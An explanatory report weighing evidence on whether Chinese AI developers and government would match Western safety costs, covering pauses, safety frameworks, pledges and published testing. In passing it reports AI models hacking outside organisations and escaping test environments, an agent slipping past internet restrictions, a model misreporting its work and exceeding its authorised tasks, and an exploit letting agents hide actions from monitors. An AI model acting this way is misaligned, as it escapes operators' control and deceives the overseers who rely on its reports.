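# Would China match Western spending on AI safety? The evidence on Chinese developers and the Chinese government

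## What would it mean for China to match Western AI safety costs?

AI safety work consists of the tests, monitoring and restrictions developers use to try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting against their operators' intentions. This work costs money and takes time. Competing companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A standard objection to Western developers spending more on safety, or slowing down for its sake, is that Chinese developers would not do the same, so Western restraint would only give them the lead.

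The opposite of that prediction is matching, or reciprocity. China would match Western safety costs if its developers bore comparable costs on the condition that Western developers did too. A Chinese company that tests its models because a regulator in Beijing requires it is not reciprocating, but its tests still weaken the claim that Chinese rivals bear no safety costs.

Donald Trump made this objection on 26 September 2026, just after a summit with Xi Jinping. He said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted brakes meant to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reposted by ChinaTechNews. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes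 globalist regulation of AI* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the United States back against China. His claim of a long lead is in some tension with this warning, because a delay is less risky for a country that is far ahead.

Developers make a similar argument. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. That argument applies to any rival, Chinese or American. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds a geopolitical reason. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him calling a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must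 not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wrote this in an essay announcing that Anthropic would slow down, so his objection rules out stopping but still allows substantial sacrifices for safety.

### The parts of a safety cost

A safety cost is whatever a developer gives up for safety. These costs differ in how much they hurt the developer, who can see them, and whether the developer gets anything in return.

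Testing is the most familiar safety cost. In a dangerous-capability test, testers check whether a model could give serious help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could act outside human control. Doing this properly means trying hard to make the model dangerous. OpenAI staff did this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose trained parameters (its "weights") the company published. They trained the model further towards biological, chemical and cyber misuse, checked whether the result reached the company's "High" level of risk, and concluded that it did not. The work required skilled staff and computing power for a version of the model that no customer would ever use.

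Incidents in 2026 showed that testing also needs expensive containment. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, according to KTVU. Google and Meta disclosed similar break-ins during cybersecurity tests of their models. A developer that runs no hacking tests avoids this kind of accident but doesn't learn what its model can do.

The clearest staffing numbers come from Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The earlier group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models. These employees' salaries are a small sacrifice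 compared with the capability research they are no longer doing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with an estimated overhead of roughly 20 per cent of the computing power it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. That is about 200 extra chips for every 1,000 running a monitored model. The system begins with detectors that use little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.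 The overhead continues for as long as the model runs, and it would be a greater burden for a developer that is already short of chips.

The objection is mostly about delay. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, Mathur reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. On Amodei's range, six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead, assuming that Chinese developers lose no time of their own and that the finished model is delayed by the full six weeks. These estimates are uncertain. Axios also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found the American advantage in model quality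 largely gone, and people who doubt that good benchmark scores show China has solved its shortage of advanced chips.

Amodei notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would therefore lose Anthropic more ground to OpenAI or Google than to DeepSeek or Alibaba. Even if Beijing promised restraint and kept its word, Anthropic would still face that pressure from its American competitors.

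Refusals and restricted access drive away customers. A model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and a model that stops to ask permission gets less done. Anthropic has committed to maintaining classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons, with exemptions for trusted users, whom someone has to vet. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and grades nine developers on their safety practices. Revenue lost to refusals is much harder to estimate than the value of a contract, because customers who leave seldom say why.

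Security differs from other safety costs because much of it directly benefits the developer. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it has built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This slows research but also protects the lead at issue in the objection, so a company afraid of Chinese competition has reason to pay for it whatever China does. Anthropic also expects some security costs to fall under reciprocity, since its policy says that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

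Another safety measure is to withhold a model's weights, because once a developer releases them, anyone can run or alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so withholding weights is already part of its business. A developer that wins users by giving its models away could lose most of its reach by doing the same. Axios reports that GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, drew praise in Silicon Valley for matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, meaning its ability to carry out long tasks by itself. Had its developer kept the weights private on safety grounds, it would have given up much of that attention. An identical rule for both countries would therefore burden their developers unequally, which makes it harder to say what counts as "comparable".

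The last part is stopping a training run that is planned or under way. Until 2026, this was mostly something companies promised to do in hypothetical circumstances.

### What Western developers paid in 2026

Under the ordinary Western baseline, leading American developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting their safety tests and the results. They also let outside organisations examine some systems before or after release. Two such organisations, the American AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

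The extraordinary costs began in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then gradually restored the work. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day, as were many workloads for Astra, a forthcoming model that it suspected of reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

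A second stoppage followed within weeks. On 20 September OpenAI found that an agent working on a search exercise had queried a public chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions, and it paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

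According to Report's *Axios* (2026), an Azerbaijani agency's summary of Axios coverage, Anthropic also suspended some of its cyber tests and some high-risk training environments in August after several cases of unauthorised behaviour by its models, and later resumed most of the training with tighter monitoring and isolation. The six-week delay followed in November, along with a rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the rule as part of an effort to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human intervention. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before the announcement.

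Between these events, on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, where it sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. According to *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (PYMNTS, 2026), the Wall Street Journal called this a rare instance of a major AI company calling off a release over safety.

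OpenAI's two announced training pauses total 25 days, though they did not cover the same work. Both followed incidents, and a company whose software has just escaped onto the internet has many reasons to stop and fix the flaw, including legal ones. Anthropic's six weeks are better evidence of willingness to make sacrifices for safety, since Amodei says that no incident prompted them. The GPT-6.1 Astra case falls somewhere between, because a model that misreports its own work is both unsafe and a poor product.

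Safety efforts also vary among Western companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's company, and ranked the French developer Mistral last of the nine. A Chinese developer could match either company with little effort. But people who ask whether China would match the West usually mean OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and those three are the relevant standard for the objection.

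### The retreat from pause pledges

Actual costs rose during 2026, but promises weakened. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, including when it would not train or release a model. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier framework defined capability levels, set the protections each one required, and committed the company to pause if those protections were missing. Anthropic (2026) removed that unconditional pledge in version 3.0, announced on 24 February. According to Semafor's summary, one executive reasoned that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

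In place of the pledge, Anthropic set out a table with three columns: capability thresholds, what the company plans to do at each threshold regardless of other companies, and what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide recommendations. In an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, Anthropic says it aims to stay in line with those recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. A Western company has therefore adopted a policy of matching in the strict sense. Anthropic argues that the risk comes from the whole field, and that a cautious company that drops out leaves the field to less cautious ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had told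 people that it would not go ahead if doing so was dangerous and then abandoned the commitment.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near their red lines, some of them citing competitors. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these calls depend on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and that nobody offers to go first. The calls also leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide when it was over.

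The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents. A reader relying only on the pledges in June would have concluded that no leading Western developer would stop training alone. Two months later, OpenAI had stopped alone for two weeks. It now presents that pause as proof of its commitment to slow or stop development that it cannot make safe, writing that it "put this commitment into action". Pledges had proved a poor guide, both overstating and understating what developers would do, and the same caution applies to anything a Chinese company has signed.

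### What the law requires in the West

Few of these costs are legally required. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's comparable RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws make much of the testing and publishing compulsory for companies that sell in those places. None sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe their pauses as their own decisions.

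Washington has mostly opposed further state rules. According to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI and create a task force to challenge state laws in court, though the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July against freezing such laws for ten years. The leading companies have signed an accord with Trump to police themselves. Yet the federal government also imposed one of the year's heaviest burdens. In June the Commerce Department cited national security and used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its powerful hacking-capable model Mythos, within days of its public release. A company can hardly claim credit for a delay that the government forces on it. Amodei now asks for legislation with mandatory risk assessments,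 independent testing and regulators who can block a release or a training run.

### The Chinese actors

The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM series), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), and the large internet companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Several of them publish the weights of their strongest models.

The Chinese government matters at least as much as the developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and its ethics rules, and the Foreign Ministry negotiates abroad. Chinese safety spending could therefore come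 from a company's own choice or from an official's instruction, and the two would be different evidence of what China would do in return for Western restraint.

### Five grades of evidence

Claims about safety, Chinese or Western, rest on evidence of very different strength. Five grades cover most of it:

1. A promise is a statement of what a developer or government intends to do. It is cheap to make, and its maker can rewrite it, as Anthropic did.
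2. Publication means documents such as safety frameworks, system cards and research papers. They give outsiders something specific to criticise. Their absence proves much less than people assume, because a company can test a model and keep the results to itself.
3. Observed conduct is what a developer visibly does, such as postponing a model or restricting who may use it. The public can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October. For the reasons, it has to rely mainly on OpenAI.
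4. A legal duty binds reluctant developers along with willing ones. Its worth depends on enforcement, and on whether the law is aimed at frontier dangers or at something else, such as forbidden speech.
5. Conduct that outsiders can check is conduct that people independent of the developer have the access to confirm. METR's and Redwood's work inside OpenAI is an example on the Western side. Open-weight models offer another, since anyone can download one and measure how readily it helps with an attack.

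The order is only a rough ranking, because a law that nobody enforces may be worth less than a single delayed release. The grades can also favour either country. Outsiders can freely probe a Chinese open-weight model, but they can hardly see a training pause inside a closed American company unless the company invites them in.

The ranking rests on the idea of a costly signal, an act that is informative because someone insincere would find it too expensive to perform. Suppose that being believed is worth *g* to a developer, for example through lighter regulation or a rival's restraint. The act costs a sincere developer *c*ₛ, after subtracting whatever it values about the added safety, and it costs an insincere developer *c*ᵢ. The act separates the two when *c*ₛ < *g* < *c*ᵢ, because only the sincere developer gains by performing it. Signing a pledge fails this test because it costs almost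 nothing, so an insincere developer will sign as readily as anyone. A six-week delay comes closer, because only a company that cares about the risk gets something for the lost time.

Expense alone doesn't show a commitment to safety, because developers do expensive things for other reasons. A developer may postpone a model because it has run out of chips or because the model is bad, and then say it was being cautious. Even Anthropic's six-week delay also gave it better protection for its own trade secrets. A delay at DeepSeek or Alibaba should be judged the same way, by what the company gave up and whether it would have delayed anyway for reasons unrelated to safety.

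## What have Chinese developers promised, and have they kept the promises?

Chinese developers have signed two sets of safety promises. Companies from several countries first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, known as the Seoul commitments, at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the Chinese industry commitments), in December 2024. Both are voluntary, and neither names anyone who could inspect or penalise signatories. Only the Seoul commitments set a task with a deadline, so they offer the clearest test of whether a Chinese company keeps its promises.

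### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on behalf of 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. One of the 16, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), was Chinese. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, just under nine months after the announcement.

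Eight clauses set out what the companies would do:

1. Assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how the company chose them, give examples, and track how close each model comes.
3. Explain which safeguards would keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
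4. Say what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold. It may go on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme, if no safeguard is enough, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
6. Assign responsibilities and sufficient resources inside the company.
7. Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government.
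8. Explain what part governments, academics and others play in assessing its models and its framework.

Keeping the fourth clause could be very expensive, because a company might have to abandon a model it had already paid to train. The UK government highlighted this promise in its press release and noted that the companies making it included some "from China and the UAE". However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. The commitments also cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer some months behind the leaders could argue that the commitments do not yet apply to it.

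Other Chinese companies had the chance to sign. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the commitments' creators approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. He hoped that more would join in Paris. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one round of additions, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. According to MLex (2025), the new signatories were two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Three of the 20 signatories were then Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot AI did not join.

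### The Chinese industry commitments

Most of those absentees instead signed the domestic text, released by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Refusing to sign would have meant turning down a body with official backing, so companies may have signed as much to stay on good terms with the government as out of concern about AI.

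AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the 17 companies under their registered names. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology", and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The others are Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu (Z.ai), 01.AI, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, Ant, the security company 360, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and China Mobile. Moonshot AI is the only leading developer not on this first list. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both texts.

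The Chinese text has six pledges:

- **Organisation:** name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialised teams, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
- **Testing:** test models before each release or update, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails.
- **Data:** detect attempts to poison the training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it.
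- **Infrastructure:** run regular penetration tests on hardware and software, and prepare a response to security incidents.
- **Transparency:** disclose safety governance measures and tell users what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
- **Research:** study the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

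Singer finds that some passages are identical to the Seoul text and thinks it directly inspired the Chinese one. He sees a familiar pattern in which China moves towards an international practice by first launching a domestic version with Chinese roots. He is probably right about the borrowing, but the Chinese companies left out the promises that could be most expensive to keep.

The Chinese text has no threshold for intolerable risk. Its "baseline" could mean a red line or just a starting point for measurement, and the text has no stated consequence if a model crosses it. It also has no promise to halt, no duty to publish a safety framework, and no mention of outside evaluators. A company could test a model, find it dangerous, describe the danger in the documentation and release it anyway without clearly breaking any of the six pledges.

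The red-teaming pledges also differ. Only the Seoul text promises red-teaming to identify severe threats, although Singer writes that both do. The Chinese pledge gives priority to a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. It clearly covers a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, but may not cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

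The Chinese text has some advantages over the Seoul text. It calls for "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a subject the Seoul text never mentions, and for tests before every update as well as every release. Its pledges on data and infrastructure are also more detailed, but they mostly cover security work that companies have their own reasons to do.

A revised version, the *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, followed in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *AI Safety Index* quotes parts of it on baselines and safeguards, which are worded almost the same as in December 2024. The index lists the Chinese commitments as "Not Applicable" in its comparison of how companies turn their risk tolerance into specific thresholds. The revision apparently did not add a point at which a company must stop.

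### Who has published a safety framework?

The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, almost 16 months after the Paris deadline. Five of the nine developers it graded had a published framework by then, and all five were American.

| Developer | Commitments signed | Latest published framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | April 2026 | B- |
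| OpenAI | Seoul | April 2025 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul (as Google) | April 2026 | C |
| Meta | Seoul | April 2026 | C- |
| xAI | Seoul | August 2025 | D |
| Z.ai | Seoul and Chinese | None | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese | None | D- |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | None | F |
| Mistral | Seoul | None | F |

Z.ai has broken its promise to publish a framework by February 2025. It still had not published one by June 2026, and neither had Mistral, which made the same promise. The exception for commercial secrets does little to excuse either company, because it concerns how much detail to disclose, and a framework can leave out sensitive details.

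Alibaba and DeepSeek never promised to publish a safety framework, so not having one doesn't breach anything they signed. Their closest promise was to "proactively disclose safety and security governance measures". The institute recommends that both publish a safety framework and a governance structure, which suggests that they have fallen short of that pledge, though its wording is vague enough to make this debatable. MiniMax and 01.AI did promise a framework, three days before it was due, but the index does not grade either company.

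The American frameworks also fall short of the Seoul commitments, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The index finds that thresholds are rarely quantitative, which leaves outsiders little to check. Google DeepMind's thresholds are all qualitative, as are most of OpenAI's. Meta gives numbers for cyberattacks but discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

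xAI is an odd case because it is more willing than most to use numbers. It defines a catastrophic misuse event by more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it sets quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. But its framework does not say how a breach would trigger any particular safeguard, and it names nobody with the authority to decide. One reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

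Developers outside China also have a mixed record on the sixth Seoul clause, which covers assigning responsibilities. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its policy. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. American developers' retreat from their pledges to pause is also hard to reconcile with the fourth clause, which has no exception for what competitors do.

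The table lists the date of each framework's latest version, so we can't tell from it who met the Paris deadline. xAI's current framework, for instance, is dated six months after the deadline, but its first version may have come out in time.

### The Chinese companies' defence

Z.ai is the only Chinese developer that answered the institute's survey for the index. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

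When a questionnaire asked about its safety framework, Z.ai chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The word "yet" was part of the questionnaire, so it should not be read as a promise to publish one. Z.ai also said that it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) safe and controllable, but that it has not published the plan because the field is developing quickly and "many uncertainties" surround the solutions. Every company that has published a framework faces the same uncertainty, and the Seoul commitments let signatories change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

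Z.ai also said that its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff. It described their work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and did not mention longer-term research. It said it had not commissioned independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release, although Seoul signatories affirmed external red-teaming as a best practice.

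Z.ai ticked every emergency measure on the list. It said it had held a live drill in the past year, kept a round-the-clock duty roster, set up contacts with government agencies and successfully tested returning a deployed model to an earlier version within 12 hours. The institute credits it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". A rollback protects users of Z.ai's own service but does not affect copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

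Z.ai also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's policy, since OpenAI reported in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. But the value of Z.ai's policy depends on where the threshold is, which outsiders cannot tell without a published framework.

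The broader defence is that Chinese companies take direction from the government, so they have less need to write their own policies. The Future of Life Institute, which set out this argument for its reviewers, says American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies tend to follow draft laws and official standards, sometimes before these take effect, to keep regulators' goodwill. The institute says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to obey their own commitments or official guidance. If official guidance does more to change behaviour, counting published frameworks makes Chinese developers look worse than they are.

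This defence would be stronger if the guidance covered the same dangers. According to the index, China has no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A company that defers to the government therefore has few firm instructions on biological weapons or loss of control. The index calls a strategy of complete deference on highly advanced AI "complete passivity".

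Z.ai could have worked with regulators and still published a framework, because the Seoul text invites companies to set thresholds with input from their home governments. Political conditions in China evidently do not rule out publication, since Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

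### How much does a signature predict?

Nine graded developers are too few to tell whether companies published a framework because they signed the Seoul commitments or because they are American. Five of the seven that signed have published one, and neither of the two that didn't sign has. Nationality predicts the results even better, since all five American developers have published a framework and none of the other four has.

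Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the summit, so those three were committing to something they already did. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral had no framework when they signed. Meta and xAI now have one, but both are American companies that now have a legal duty in California to publish it. Z.ai and Mistral still have none. Signing may have helped, but its separate effect cannot have been very large.

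The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, provides similar evidence. Mistral signed the code but still has no published framework, while Meta has one, which the reviewers graded C-, despite refusing to sign.

Personal signatures should also be interpreted with caution. In October 2025, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Zhang may well be sincere, but a ban would most affect the companies closest to superintelligence, and Z.ai is behind them, so he could support it without much harm to his own company.

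Z.ai is also the only Chinese company that has both made a promise with a deadline and been graded on it. It failed, which shows that signing a promise doesn't guarantee a company will keep it. But the French company Mistral failed in the same way, so it is hard to blame anything specific to China, and this record gives about as much reason to doubt a French company's signature as a Chinese one's.

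## What safety testing do Chinese developers publish?

Chinese developers publish safety results for very few of the models they release. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported finding a published safety result for 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, or 3.6 per cent. The companies may do much more testing than they publish, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

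### What SemiAnalysis counted

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes a review of nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The review ran from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The researchers gathered 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date and licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

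The review counted a disclosure only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model. A general claim that a company had trained a model to be safe, or had evaluated it, did not count. The disclosure could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. A single toxicity score would therefore count, even though it wouldn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

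| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the named model, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for the named model, available only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result that counted | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows come from subtraction. The 13 releases in the third row presumably had only general claims of the kind SemiAnalysis excluded.

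When developers publish safety results matters most for open-weight models, because users can still learn about risks from results published after launch, but by then it is too late to keep the weights private.

The 3.6 per cent also depends on what counts as a release. Developers often publish one model in several sizes and versions, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's result to the smaller versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score 10 per cent, while a company that released one model with one toxicity score would get 100 per cent. Because companies divide and name their versions differently, SemiAnalysis warned against treating the shares as a safety ranking.

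Counting each variant separately makes some sense, since a smaller version may not refuse the same requests as the flagship. But small models are usually less capable of serious harm, so hundreds of untested variants are less worrying than the raw count suggests. The starting date also lowers the share, because it includes models from before ChatGPT, when few developers anywhere published much about safety.

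SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it). This finding avoids the problems with the 3.6 per cent figure and is much better evidence of a gap. It covers only the strongest models, so the number of small variants a company releases doesn't affect it.

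### Unpublished tests

Baptista, the Reuters reporter who covered the review, notes that it measures what companies made public, not whether they tested their models internally. Some of the 813 releases with no disclosure were probably tested. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that developers must run a battery of tests and submit them to regulators, though most of these tests concern political and social content.

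There is little evidence about tests for more serious dangers. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cites one unnamed person who said that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for such risks. This person may have had inside knowledge, but gave outsiders nothing they could check. According to the article, American companies publish such findings and Chinese companies do not. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, claims that Chinese companies do not test for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier models. An outside observer can see that documents are missing, but that does not establish that nobody ran the tests.

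Official testing bodies also withhold some results for individual models. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it reported most of the results without naming the models, so readers can see how the models did on average but usually can't tell which ones did worst.

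If a Chinese developer has published no safety results, that is weak evidence that it doesn't test. Publication is rare in China, so a company that tests carefully may look the same as one that doesn't test at all. The evidence would be stronger if most companies that test also published their results. As an invented example, suppose that half of all developers test for dangerous capabilities. If only one in ten of those publishes the results, learning that a particular developer has published nothing lowers the chance that it tests from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent. If nine in ten publish, the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

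### The missing American figure

SemiAnalysis did not run the same count on American developers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches. Counting every small, old and experimental American model since 2021 by the same rules would also give a share well below 100 per cent, but for those three companies it would almost certainly exceed 3.6 per cent. The share for the rest of the American industry is harder to guess.

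California's SB 53 also gives large American developers a legal reason to publish. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. Some of the gap reflects this difference in law, and a Chinese developer might publish more if Beijing required it. But OpenAI and Anthropic published safety reports before California's law, so the law can't explain the whole gap.

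### DeepSeek from R1 to V4.1

DeepSeek has published a good deal of safety testing once, but very little at other times. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, along with free downloadable weights and a technical paper. The paper describes a late stage of training that rewarded R1 for helpful and harmless answers, but it reports no results from safety benchmarks.

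R1 scored 63.7 per cent on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. DeepSeek wrote that the model would have scored above 70 per cent without safety training, which made it refuse some of the questions. DeepSeek evidently accepted a lower score on a public benchmark to keep these refusals. The benchmark cannot show whether the refusals prevented serious harm or merely avoided forbidden topics.

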